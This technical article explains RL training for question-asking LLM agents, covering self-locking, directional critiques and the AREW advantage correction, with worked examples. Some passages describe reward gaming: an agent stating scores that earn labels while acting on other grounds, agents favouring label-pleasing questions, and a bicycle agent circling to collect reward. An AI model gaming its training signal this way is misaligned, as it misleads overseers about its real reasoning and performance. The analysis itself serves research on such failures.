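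Finally, the theorem treats the two halves of an update separately, bounding the effect of the action-selection gradient on informativeness and the effect of the belief-tracking gradient on belief-tracking capability. In a language model the same weights are used for both, so learning to interpret replies might also directly improve the questions. Under the same assumptions, including these cross-effects would replace the zero in the inequality with a positive number and increase $\alpha$ and $\beta_C$, while $\beta_I$ would stay the same. Improvement would still be slow when both indices were low, but the minimum escape time would be shorter.

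### What the theory can still explain

The central argument doesn't depend on most of these assumptions. If all the questions an agent might ask lead to nearly the same expected reward, their advantages are small, and so is the average update to its choice of questions. The expected rewards could plausibly be this similar because the agent uses the replies poorly. The missing proofs mainly affect the exact limits and the time to escape.

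Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result without any model of beliefs. For a prompt $x$, let $V(x)$ be the model's expected reward and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward across its possible outputs. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens and $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the model's token scores respond to its weights. When the reward hardly varies, the gradient is close to zero, even if much better outputs exist. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

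This result applies to an agent that almost always fails on a particular patient, but not to one that succeeds half the time, because a reward of 0 or 1 then has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible. A self-locked agent's rewards may vary widely for reasons unrelated to its questions. The two theorems share a principle, but the one by Razin and colleagues doesn't prove that self-locking occurs.

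Training software usually rescales small gradients, but Razin and colleagues point out that Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute little compared with the others. The same probably applies within an interview. If asking better questions has a weak effect on reward and reading the patient's description more carefully has a strong one, rescaling the combined gradient won't change which contributes more.

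This could explain how reward rises while both indices stay low. In the theory, the agent's initial belief is fixed, but in practice training can improve it. That is one possible interpretation of the "Unknown" test in MediQ.

The theorem only limits improvement, so it is less helpful where question scores fall during training. Liu and colleagues describe how such a decline can happen. When the agent misuses information, as in the isoniazid example, the low reward discourages it from gathering that information again, which gives it even less chance to learn how to use it. For this to happen on average, useful replies must do more harm than useless ones, for example because the agent misinterprets them. Zou and colleagues assume that the average harm is the same for every question, which makes the theorem easier to prove but rules out perhaps the most direct way for questions to get worse.

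Liu and colleagues also show that the delay can be severe. They prove, in a simple example with few states, that training exploration and task performance with separate objectives can reduce the number of samples needed by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. Their agents had to learn both skills from a poor start, whereas a pretrained language model already has some ability to ask questions and interpret answers. It may therefore begin outside the self-locking regime, where Zou and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply.

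A little other training may be enough to strengthen a weak signal. Razin and colleagues tested GPT-2 and T5-base, two small older models, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts with poor rewards that hardly varied, and reinforcement learning barely improved results on those prompts. Brief training on example answers made the rewards vary more. On some datasets, examples for only 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after training on examples for all of them. The search agents that first learned to retrieve passages and then improved further on the final reward alone fit this pattern.

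## What is a directional critique, and where does it come from?

When the final reward does little to show which questions are better, training can also use feedback from directional critiques. A directional critique is a label $z_t$ on one step of an episode. The label is +1 if training should make the step more likely, −1 if less likely, and 0 if it gives no guidance.

Zou and colleagues label each question separately from the belief update that follows it. In the isoniazid example, the question about medicines deserves +1 and the agent's failure to revise its scores deserves −1, although both occur in the same failed interview.

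### A sign without a size

A calibrated score would measure how much each step contributed to the result. Suppose one question raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 40% to 65%, and another raises it from 65% to 66%. Their calibrated scores would be 0.25 and 0.01, which add up to the total gain of 0.26. Their directional critiques would both be +1, and the sum of those labels has no meaningful interpretation.

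A sign takes less work to obtain than a magnitude. To estimate the 0.25, a developer could run the interview to its end many times, starting from just before the question and again from just after the reply. Even with 100 runs from each point, the standard error would be about 0.07. Assigning a +1 may only require checking that the patient answered. Zou and colleagues don't claim that the labels measure a step's contribution, and they expect some labels to be wrong.

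A label can also have the opposite sign from the true advantage, which measures how much better or worse a question is than the agent's average question in the same situation. If an agent usually asks about the decisive symptom but this time asks about a minor one, the question has a negative advantage, but a rule that only checks for new information would still label it +1.

### Directional feedback for optimisers

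*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "directional" for a related kind of feedback. It studies language models that propose an output, receive feedback and try to improve the output. A customer who complains that the coffee is too hot gives directional feedback, because the barista knows to make it cooler, though not by how much. A complaint that the temperature isn't right identifies the problem but not the direction, and a score alone identifies neither.

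In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ten steps to find the lowest point of a function of two variables. The directional feedback was the function's gradient, and the non-directional feedback named the variable to change. Both models searched better with feedback than with scores alone, and their final answers were about as good as those of ordinary gradient descent. When only scores were available, a language model could infer some useful feedback from past attempts, but this helped less than the gradient.

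In another experiment, a model wrote poems with a set number of syllables per line. The directional feedback included a line's syllable count and whether to add or remove syllables. Neither experiment tested direction alone, because a gradient has a size as well as a sign, and a syllable count can be used to work out exactly how far a line is from its target.

Nie and colleagues put the feedback in the model's prompt, where it describes how to change the output. In AREW, a directional critique goes to the training algorithm and indicates only whether an action should become more or less likely. The agent never reads it. If the agent asks a patient which hand they write with and the question gets −1, the label doesn't indicate that medicines would be a better topic. The agent has to find better questions by trying them, because the labels apply only to questions it has asked. Nie and colleagues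 list policy gradients among the methods for problems without directional feedback.

### Preference estimation

In the film task, the label for a question follows the action-selection score. A comparison gets +1 if it involves a trade-off, meaning each film is better on at least one attribute the user considers. It gets −1 if there is no trade-off, or if the comparison is repeated or invalid. The rule doesn't use the user's reply, so a program could label the question before the user answers.

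The label becomes less useful as the number of attributes grows. If the films' scores were independent and never tied, one film would win on every attribute in a quarter of random comparisons with three attributes, but in only 1 of 128 with eight. Almost any new comparison in the full variant of the task would then get +1, and the label would mainly discourage repeated and invalid questions. But the scores may not be independent. If they were, 75% of random comparisons with three attributes would involve a trade-off, whereas only about 5% of comparisons did for the agent trained only on the outcome reward. Either the scores are strongly correlated or that agent did far worse than chance.

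A belief update gets a nonzero label only if the question was informative. The label is then the sign of the belief-tracking score, which is the change in cosine similarity between the agent's guess and the true weights. This rule can penalise a sensible inference. Suppose the true weights for action and humour are 0.6 and 0.5, and the agent has guessed 0.5 for both. The user prefers the film with more action, so the agent changes its guess to 0.7 and 0.4. The agent is right that action matters more, but it overshoots, so the similarity falls from 0.996 to 0.985 and the update gets a label of −1.

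### Medical interviews

In MediQ, a question gets +1 if it is new and the patient gives information in reply, and −1 if it repeats an earlier question or the patient cannot answer. Zou and colleagues also tried a stricter version. They altered the agent's previous scores, had it choose a question again, and marked the original question as uninformative if the new one used nearly the same words. This discourages questions the agent would ask regardless of its beliefs, but a question about medicines may be the best choice under many different beliefs.

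The rule for belief updates depends on the patient's reply. If the patient cannot answer, the agent should keep its beliefs unchanged, so the update gets +1 if the margin between the correct diagnosis and the highest-rated wrong one stays the same, and −1 if it changes.

If the patient does give information, the agent makes a second, counterfactual update from the same starting scores, with "Unknown" in place of the real reply. Write $w_{t-1}$ for the scores before the reply, $w_t$ for the scores after the real reply and $w_t^{\text{cf}}$ for the scores after "Unknown". The label is +1 if

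$$\|w_t^{\text{cf}} - w_{t-1}\| \le \|w_t - w_{t-1}\|$$

and −1 otherwise. In other words, the real reply must move the scores at least as far as "Unknown" does.

This rule departs from Zou and colleagues' general definition of a belief label, which is the sign of the change in the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer. The MediQ rule checks how far the scores move after an informative reply, but not whether they move towards the truth. It also gives +1 for a tie. An agent that ignores every reply doesn't change its scores in either case, so all its updates get +1. The agent that ignored the isoniazid answer would therefore get a positive label for the failure the method is supposed to correct. A strict inequality would fix this, and the code may already use one.

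An invented interview illustrates the rules. The patient has numb feet, and the candidate causes are diabetes (A), vitamin B6 deficiency (B), an underactive thyroid (C) and alcohol (D). The correct answer is B, because isoniazid can deplete vitamin B6. All scores start at 0.5. The example assumes that if any of the patient's real replies had been "Unknown" instead, the agent would have left its scores unchanged.

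| Turn | Topic of the question | Reply | Scores for A, B, C, D afterwards | Question label | Update label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current medicines | Isoniazid for six months | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Current medicines again | Isoniazid for six months | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | Thyroid disease in the family | Cannot answer | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Alcohol | Never drinks | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | +1 | +1 |
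| 5 | Writing hand | Right | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | Blood sugar | Normal last week | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | +1 | +1 |

The agent chooses diabetes and earns a reward of 0. The labels for turns 1 to 4 still mark the questions about medicines and alcohol as useful, which the final reward can't do. They also mark the change at turn 3 as unjustified.

The labels for the last two turns are less helpful. The question about the patient's writing hand is useless but gets +1 because the patient can answer it. At turn 6, the agent treats a normal blood sugar result as evidence for diabetes, and the update gets +1 because the scores changed a lot. A label based on the belief-tracking score would have caught this mistake, since the margin fell from 0.1 to −0.2.

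### Faulty devices

FloDial began as a test of whether a dialogue system could follow a flowchart. In *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) collected 2,738 dialogues based on 12 troubleshooting flowcharts for cars and laptops. Each decision point is a question for the customer, and each answer leads to another question or to a solution.

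*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned the dataset into a task of identifying which of 153 possible faults a customer is facing. GPT-4, when simply prompted to ask questions, found the right fault in only 43.7% of cases, even with the full list of faults and up to 20 turns.

In Zou and colleagues' version, the agent reads a description of the problem and a list of candidate explanations, one of which is correct. It can ask up to ten yes-or-no questions, but it can't ask directly whether a candidate is correct. A language model plays the customer and replies "Yes" or "No" if the question matches a diagnostic item in the reference data, and "Unknown" if it doesn't. After each reply, the agent can raise or lower each candidate's score by 0.1 or leave it unchanged.

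A question gets +1 if the answer is "Yes", 0 if it is "No" and −1 if it is "Unknown". After a "Yes" or "No", the belief update gets +1 if the agent's score for the true fault rises, and −1 if it falls or stays the same. After "Unknown", the update gets +1 only if the scores don't change.

The rule for updates can penalise correct reasoning by elimination. Suppose a car won't start because its battery is flat, and the customer confirms that there is fuel in the tank. The agent lowers its score for an empty tank and leaves its score for a flat battery at 0.5. The scores are independent, so lowering one doesn't raise the others, and the rule therefore gives the update −1.

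### Customer service

Zou and colleagues also use directional critiques in the telecom tasks of $\tau^2$-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A step that calls a software tool gets −1 if the call fails or repeats an earlier one, and +1 if the call matches one of the benchmark's expected actions that the agent hasn't already matched. An agent that solves the problem with different actions may therefore get few positive labels.

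### What the labels require

Zou and colleagues describe these signals as easy to obtain. How easy depends on the label:

| Label | Information required |
|---|---|
| Preference estimation, question | The films' scores and the agent's earlier questions |
| Preference estimation, update | The correct answer (the user's true weights) |
| MediQ, question | The patient's reply and the agent's earlier questions |
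| MediQ, update after an informative reply | A second update by the agent, after "Unknown" |
| MediQ, update after an uninformative reply | The correct answer, to calculate the margin |
| FloDial, question | The customer's reply |
| FloDial, update after "Yes" or "No" | The correct answer (the true fault) |
| FloDial, update after "Unknown" | The agent's scores before and after |
| Telecom, negative | The result of the tool call and the agent's earlier calls |
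| Telecom, positive | A reference solution (the benchmark's expected actions) |

Requiring a correct answer adds little work in these tasks, because the developer already uses it to calculate the final reward. Requiring a reference solution adds more, because someone has to write out how to reach the result. The belief labels also depend on the agent scoring a fixed list of candidates or attributes, which an agent writing a research report doesn't have.

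Labelling would be harder with real people than it is with the replies in MediQ and FloDial. In FloDial, an irrelevant question gets "Unknown" because it matches nothing in the reference data. A real customer could answer an irrelevant question, such as whether their car is red, and the question would then get +1 or 0. The labelling rule needs only the reply, but the simulated customer relies on reference data to produce it.

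Simulated users also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the patient or customer. In a 10% sample of the dialogues, they judged 94.4% of its replies accurate in medical diagnosis and 92.9% in troubleshooting. Zou and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as the simulated user for MediQ and FloDial. If this model wrongly replies "Unknown", a good question gets −1 even though the program has applied the rule correctly.

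### What the labels miss

The FloDial rule undervalues the answer "No". Hu and colleagues base their choice of questions on expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty from a reply. If a question has probability $p$ of a "Yes" and each possible fault determines the answer, the expected gain in bits is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The formula is symmetric in "Yes" and "No", and its value is highest when the two are equally likely. Suppose there are eight equally likely faults, seven of which would lead to a "Yes". A "Yes" rules out one fault and provides 0.19 bits of information, while a "No" identifies the fault and provides 3 bits. Yet the question gets +1 after a "Yes" and 0 after a "No".

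The wording of a question can also change its label. Asking whether a battery is flat gives the same information as asking whether it is charged, but only one of these questions gets a "Yes". An agent could collect more positive labels by asking the customer to confirm what is already likely, even though a question with a less predictable answer would provide more information.

Some questions are useful only because of what they make possible later. In one example from Raghu and colleagues, the agent needs to know whether a car battery reads over 12 volts, so it may begin by asking whether the customer can use a voltmeter. The answer rules out no faults, but it tells the agent whether to explain the measurement first. The labelling rules for questions don't look ahead, and under Zou and colleagues' version this question would probably match no diagnostic item and get −1. Because a reward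 for a single step overlooks its later effects, Hu and colleagues simulate up to three steps ahead before choosing a question.

Another limitation of belief labels is that they depend on the belief readout, which Zou and colleagues don't assume matches the agent's internal belief. An agent may state one judgement and act on another, like the search agents that recognised useless results but kept querying. It might even learn to state scores that earn positive labels while choosing its questions on some other basis. This matters less for the final result in preference estimation, where the last stated guess is the answer that determines the reward.

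Zou and colleagues tested whether the method depends on the exact wording of the readout prompt by rewording it to encourage larger changes in confidence on the gated film task with three attributes. The agent trained with AREW still earned far more reward than one trained with PPO alone, so the method doesn't depend on one exact prompt. The test compared only rewards, so the scores the agent states could still differ from whatever determines its next question.

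## How does a critique change the training update?

A label of +1 or −1 has no natural scale, so the training algorithm needs a rule for combining it with the advantage. Zou and colleagues derive AREW's rule from a comparison of decisions within a single episode, where each decision is either a question or a belief update. Decisions labeled +1 should become more likely relative to those labeled −1.

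### From labels to advantages

Let $P$ be the number of decisions in an episode with a label of +1, and $N$ the number with −1. Write $\log \pi_t$ for the log-probability that the agent gives to the decision it made at step $t$. The AREW objective for the episode is the mean log-probability of the positively labelled decisions minus that of the negatively labelled ones:

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t:\,z_t=+1}\log\pi_t \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t:\,z_t=-1}\log\pi_t.$$

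To find the gradient, replace each log-probability with its own gradient and keep the factor in front:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat L = \sum_t u_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} +1/P & \text{if } z_t=+1,\\ -1/N & \text{if } z_t=-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } z_t=0.\end{cases}$$

The coefficients $u_t$ add up to zero, because the $P$ positive ones total 1 and the $N$ negative ones total −1. The expression has the same form as the policy gradient, with $u_t$ in place of the advantage. Adding $\lambda$ times this gradient to the ordinary one therefore gives a single sum:

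$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (A_t + \lambda u_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_t\Big].$$

The algorithm replaces each advantage $A_t$ with $A_t + \lambda u_t$ and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

```
for each episode in the batch:
    compute the outcome advantage A[t] of each decision
    label each decision: z[t] = +1, 0 or -1
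    P = number of +1 labels
    N = number of -1 labels
    if P > 0 and N > 0:
        for each decision t:
            if z[t] = +1:  A[t] = A[t] + lambda / P
            if z[t] = -1:  A[t] = A[t] - lambda / N
train the critic on the final reward, as before (PPO only)
train the policy with the new advantages
```

This update treats the sampled episodes and their labels as fixed. Changing the weights also changes which questions the agent asks, and so which labels it collects. The full gradient of the average of $\hat L$ would account for this with another term that reinforces or discourages whole episodes according to their value of $\hat L$. AREW omits this term, so each label directly affects only its own decision, apart from its effect on the counts $P$ and $N$.

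The objective also has no maximum. As the probability of a negatively labelled decision approaches zero, its log-probability falls without limit and $\hat L$ keeps rising. The agent rarely samples a decision it has made very unlikely, and unsampled decisions contribute nothing to the update, which makes this less of a problem. PPO's clipping also limits how much one round of training can change the probability of any decision.

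### Two informative questions out of five

Take the earlier interview in which the agent asks five questions and only the second and fourth are informative. Those two get +1 and the other three get −1. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the corrections are $0.3/2 = +0.15$ for each informative question and $-0.3/3 = -0.10$ for each uninformative one. (The value 0.3 is only for illustration, as Zou and colleagues don't report the one they used.)

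Suppose the critic forecasts a 0.8 chance of success throughout a successful interview, so every question has an outcome advantage of 0.2. In a failed interview, it forecasts 0.4 throughout, so every question has an advantage of −0.4.

| Interview | Advantage from the outcome | New advantage, informative question | New advantage, uninformative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
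| Wrong diagnosis | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

AREW shifts credit between steps without changing the total, so the five advantages still add up to 1.0 in the successful interview and −2.0 in the failed one. The informative questions in the failed interview still have negative advantages, and the uninformative questions in the successful interview still have positive ones. A correction reverses the sign of an advantage only if it is larger in magnitude than the original advantage.

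Over many interviews, even a correction too small to reverse the sign of any advantage can change what the agent learns. Suppose the agent ignores every reply and diagnoses 60% of similar patients correctly. An informative question then has an outcome advantage of +0.4 in 60% of interviews and −0.6 in the rest, which averages to zero. If the label counts are always two and three, the correction is +0.15 every time, so the new advantage averages +0.15. The agent learns to ask the informative question even though it has not yet learned to use the answer.

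In the drift inequality, the outcome reward's push towards better questions is at most a constant times the agent's belief-tracking capability, so the push is weak when the agent tracks beliefs very poorly. The critique's correction addresses this problem because it depends on the labels, and a labelling rule such as "the patient gave new information" doesn't depend on what the agent does with the information.

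The size of the correction depends on how many labels of each sign the episode contains. For five questions and $\lambda = 0.3$:

| Informative questions | Uninformative questions | Correction per informative question | Correction per uninformative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | +0.300 | −0.075 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.150 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.100 | −0.150 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.075 | −0.300 |
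| 5 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rarer label always gets the larger correction. One good question among four bad ones gets the full +0.3, which suits an agent that is just starting to ask useful questions. As the agent improves, each good question gets a smaller correction and each remaining bad one gets a larger penalty.

### When all the labels agree

If an episode has no positive labels, or no negative ones, AREW makes no correction. Without this rule, an interview with five good questions and no bad ones would get a bonus at every step, and training would reinforce the whole episode regardless of its result.

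If the patient can't answer any of an agent's questions, every question gets −1, so the question labels provide no help to the weakest agents, which need it most. In the film task, the belief labels can't help these agents either, because an update gets 0 whenever the question before it was uninformative. In MediQ, updates after "I cannot answer" do get labels, so an agent could still learn to leave its scores unchanged.

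Few agents fail on every question in every episode, and an occasional informative question may be enough for a correction. On the film task with three attributes, the agent trained only on the outcome reward asked an informative question about once in twenty attempts. If it asked ten questions per episode, each with the same independent chance of being informative, about 60% of its episodes would contain no informative question and get no correction. In most of the others, only one question would be informative, and it would get the full $+\lambda$.

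A label of 0 doesn't provide the missing contrast. In the troubleshooting task, a question is labelled 0 when the customer answers "No", so an agent that asks only questions the customer can answer gets no negative labels and no corrections. One benefit is that the rule then stops favouring "Yes" over "No", since "No" can be the more informative reply.

AREW also does not use differences between episodes. If an agent asks five good questions in one interview and five bad ones in another, the labels distinguish the two interviews, but AREW applies no correction to either.

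With GRPO, the outcome advantages are zero when all the attempts in a group fail, but AREW can still add corrections to any attempt with labels of both signs. Zou and colleagues sampled three attempts per task. An agent with a 15% success rate, like Qwen on the two-attribute film task before training, would fail all three in about 61% of groups if every task were equally hard, and it could learn from those groups only through the labels.

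### Two kinds of label in one episode

An episode contains labels for questions and labels for belief updates. The formula uses a single $P$ and a single $N$, and Zou and colleagues say only that their notation applies to both kinds, so the algorithm could count the two kinds separately or pool them.

The choice makes a difference in the invented interview about numb feet. Its six questions got four positive labels and two negative ones, while its six updates got five positive and one negative. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the corrections would be:

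| Decision | Counted separately | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Question with +1 | +0.075 | +0.033 |
| Question with −1 | −0.150 | −0.100 |
| Update with +1 | +0.060 | +0.033 |
| Update with −1 | −0.300 | −0.100 |

Pooling cuts the penalty for the agent's one unjustified update to a third. It also changes what happens when the patient can't answer any of the agent's questions. Suppose the agent asks five questions and correctly leaves its scores unchanged each time. If questions and updates are counted separately, all five questions have −1 and all five updates have +1, so there is no correction. If they are pooled, each question would get −0.06 and each update +0.06. The failed questions would then become less likely, and other questions more likely.

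The public code accompanies a separate paper by some of the same researchers, *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced T3, a method that cuts training episodes short. In June 2026, the repository's README listed the main AREW code as still to be merged. It also described scripts that apply AREW to the telecom tasks, but each step in those tasks has a single label, so pooling doesn't apply. According to the README, a tool call in those tasks also gets −1 if it tries to change a record and has no effect.

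### Tokens and rescaling

The corrections add up to zero over decisions, but not necessarily over tokens, which are what the algorithm trains on. The log-probability of a question is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the question gets the whole correction $\lambda u_t$. Suppose the two informative questions in the example have 40 tokens each and the three uninformative ones have 20 each. The positive corrections add up to $2 \times 40 \times 0.15 = 12$ and the negative ones to $3 \times 20 \times 0.10 = 6$. The net correction over tokens is therefore $+6$, which favours the episode as a whole.

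This imbalance doesn't systematically reward long questions. To make a decision more likely, the policy gradient has to apply the same coefficient to every token in that decision, however many there are. But at each step the agent writes a short passage of reasoning before the question. If the implementation counts that passage as part of the decision, the label also reinforces or discourages the reasoning.

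GSPO uses a single advantage for each response, so it can't apply corrections that differ between steps unless the implementation splits the episode into separate responses.

Many training programs also rescale the advantages. The standard PPO code in verl, the open-source library that Zou and colleagues used for their experiments, shifts and scales the advantages across a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The effect of $\lambda$ then depends on whether the program adds the correction before or after this step.

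The paper's formula adds $\lambda u_t$ to the advantage but doesn't specify whether to do this before or after rescaling, so another team that copied a value of $\lambda$ could get a weaker or stronger correction than it intended. Suppose the advantages in a batch have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and ignore the small effect of the corrections on those two numbers. If the program adds the corrections first, the new advantages of 0.35 and 0.10 become 0.70 and 0.20 after rescaling, a difference of 0.50. If it rescales first, the outcome advantage of 0.2 becomes 0.4, and the corrections turn it into 0.55 and 0.30, a difference of 0.25. The same $\lambda$ therefore has twice the effect when the program adds the corrections first.

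The order also matters for the critic, because AREW requires it to predict only the final reward. verl calculates the critic's training target by adding the critic's prediction back to the unscaled advantage. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, this target is the final reward at every step. The program must add the corrections after this calculation, or the critic will learn to predict a mixture of the final reward and the labels.

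### What "reward-preserving" means

Zou and colleagues describe AREW as reward-preserving. The method leaves the final reward unchanged, and the critic still learns to forecast that reward. A wrong label therefore can't distort the critic's target, whereas it would if the algorithm added the labels to the reward. A wrong label can affect the critic's forecasts only by changing how the agent behaves.

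With AREW, the policy no longer follows the gradient of the outcome reward alone. Ordinary training converges when no small change in the weights would raise the average reward. AREW instead converges when the gradients from the reward and the labels cancel, which may happen at different weights.

Suppose a troubleshooting agent has one question left to choose. Asking whether the customer has a voltmeter leads to the right diagnosis 60% of the time, while asking about a symptom that the customer will confirm does so 50% of the time. The voltmeter question matches no diagnostic item and is labeled −1, and the symptom question is labeled +1. Of the agent's other four questions, two are labeled +1 and two are labeled −1.

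With $\lambda = 0.3$, the voltmeter question is one of three negatives and gets −0.10. The symptom question would be one of three positives and get +0.10. The labels therefore give the symptom question an advantage of 0.20, while the reward gives the voltmeter question an advantage of only 0.10. If the other labels stayed the same, training would move the agent towards the symptom question until the agent's success rate fell from 60% to 50%. The reward would outweigh the labels only if $\lambda$ were below 0.15.

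The correction disappears in episodes where all the agent's labels are the same, including those where every question gets +1. But if an agent that has learned to ask such questions then tries one that gets −1, that question is the only negative in its episode and gets the full $-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, it would have to raise the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points over the usual question before training reinforced it on average. An agent could therefore settle on questions that satisfy the labelling rule and never learn a better one that breaks it.

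A developer could reduce $\lambda$ to zero late in training and finish training on the outcome reward alone. This might work if the agent had by then learned to use the replies, because the reward would show which questions were worth asking. Zou and colleagues leave adaptive strengths to future work.

### When do imperfect labels help?

Because the labels are easy to produce but sometimes wrong, Zou and colleagues ask how accurate they must be. Their answer concerns action-selection informativeness, $I_{\text{AS}}$, the amount an ideal updater would learn from the agent's questions. For simplicity, they consider only questions labeled +1 or −1.

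Let $\bar A_t$ be the amount by which a question raises the ideal updater's expected final belief quality, compared with the agent's average question in the same situation. The label is correct if it has the same sign as $\bar A_t$. Write $s_t$ for the gradient of the question's log-probability. The derivation has four steps:

1. $I_{\text{AS}}$ is an average over episodes, just like the expected reward, so the policy-gradient formula applies to it: $\nabla_\theta I_{\text{AS}} = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \bar A_t s_t]$.
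2. The correction moves the weights by an extra $\eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\sum_t u_t s_t]$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small learning rate, the resulting change in $I_{\text{AS}}$ is the inner product of this movement with the gradient in step 1.
3. Multiplying out the two sums gives a term for every pair of steps. The proof keeps only the terms that pair a step with itself, which leaves $\eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \bar A_t u_t \|s_t\|^2]$.
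4. Each remaining term is positive if the label is correct and negative if it is wrong. Its size is the step's weight, $w_t = |u_t|\,|\bar A_t|\,\|s_t\|^2$.

Let $W$ be the expected total weight in an episode, and let weighted accuracy, $\text{Acc}$, be the share of that weight on correctly labelled steps. Correct labels contribute $W \times \text{Acc}$ and wrong ones subtract $W \times (1 - \text{Acc})$, so

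$$\text{extra gain in } I_{\text{AS}} \approx \eta\lambda\,W\,(2\,\text{Acc} - 1).$$

If the labels' weighted accuracy is 100%, the gain is $\eta\lambda W$. At 70% it is 40% of that, and at 50% it is zero. Below 50%, the correction makes the questions less informative.

Weighted accuracy can be very different from the share of labels that are correct. Suppose four correct labels each have a weight of 1 and one wrong label has a weight of 6. Then 80% of the labels are correct, but weighted accuracy is only 40%, and the correction does harm. A wrong label has a larger weight if the question greatly affects what an ideal updater would learn, or if the agent's probability of asking it is highly sensitive to the model's parameters.

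#### Two approximations

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they drop the terms linking different steps, which amounts to assuming that training on one question has no effect on the value of the questions asked at other steps. But in a language model, the same weights produce all the questions. If the agent asks about medicines at turn 1 and the question gets +1, training may also make it more likely to ask about medicines at turn 2, when the question is a repeat. The formula leaves out that loss, as well as benefits such as learning from one good question to ask similar ones elsewhere.

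The proof contains a second approximation that isn't labeled as one. Step 2 gives a product of two averages, which the proof replaces with the average of a product, and the two can differ a lot.

Suppose that at one point in an interview the agent asks about medicines 20% of the time and about the patient's writing hand 80% of the time. The patient can answer both, so both questions get +1, and another question in the interview gets −1. If the correction is the same for both, it can't make the agent favor one over the other. Its effects cancel on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged. But if the choice depends on a single adjustable preference, the formula gives these labels a weighted accuracy of 94% and predicts a gain.

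For a choice between two questions like this one, a critique helps on average if and only if the better question gets a higher average correction. A rule that gives both questions the same label has no average effect. Random labels don't either, but they make the updates noisier. "Better than chance" is therefore best understood to mean that, in a given situation, the labels tend to favour the more informative of the questions the agent might ask. The MediQ rule can do this when one question gets new facts and another gets "I cannot answer", but it can't rank two questions that the patient can answer.

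#### Accuracy changes as the agent learns

The correct sign for a question's label depends on what the agent usually asks. Suppose a question about a minor symptom would raise the ideal updater's belief quality by 0.02, and no question affects what the agent asks later. If the agent's average question raises belief quality by only 0.01, the minor question is better than average and +1 is the correct label. Once the average question raises it by 0.10, the minor question is worse than average and +1 is wrong. A fixed labelling rule that helps a weak agent may therefore become useless or harmful as the agent improves.

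The proposition also compares the update with the correction to the update without it. A weighted accuracy above 50% means that the correction makes the questions more informative than they would otherwise have been, to the extent that the approximations hold. If the outcome reward is pushing informativeness down, the correction may only slow the decline. The proof calculates both gradients on episodes in which the ideal updater revises the beliefs, whereas AREW trains on the agent's own episodes. An agent that updates its beliefs poorly may reach situations that never occur in the theory, and the labels may be less accurate there.

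Zou and colleagues state that an analogous result holds for belief labels but omit the proof. The belief labels matter because an agent that ignores every reply could learn to ask better questions from question labels alone, without its diagnoses becoming more accurate.

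## How does this differ from adding rewards along the way?

A developer could use the same labels more simply by adding a small bonus to the reward for every +1 and subtracting the same amount for every −1. Ordinary training programs can handle these intermediate rewards without a new rule for the advantages. But the agent then learns to maximise a mixture of the final reward and the labels, and the labels on later steps change the credit for earlier steps.

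### What the critic has to forecast

Write $\alpha$ for the size of the bonus and $z_t$ for the label at step $t$. The return, which is the total reward for an episode, becomes

$$R_{\text{int}}(\tau) = R(\tau) + \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} z_t.$$

The critic used to forecast only the final reward $R$. From the text so far, $h_t$, it must now forecast

$$V_{\text{int}}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) + \alpha\sum_{k\ge t} z_k \;\Big|\; h_t\Big].$$

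In a medical interview, this means predicting three things in addition to the diagnosis: how many of the agent's remaining questions the patient will be able to answer, how often the agent will repeat itself, and how many of its updates will satisfy the labelling rule.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the agent opens with a good question and then asks four useless ones. The labels from the first question onwards add up to −3, so they lower that question's return by 0.3. A perfect critic would remove the predictable part of this penalty by subtracting the expected total, but a real critic's errors end up in the advantages. As Zou and colleagues point out, a wrong label therefore corrupts the critic's training target and also spreads back through the advantages of earlier steps.

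### Collecting rewards instead of finishing

The best-known failure of step rewards involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

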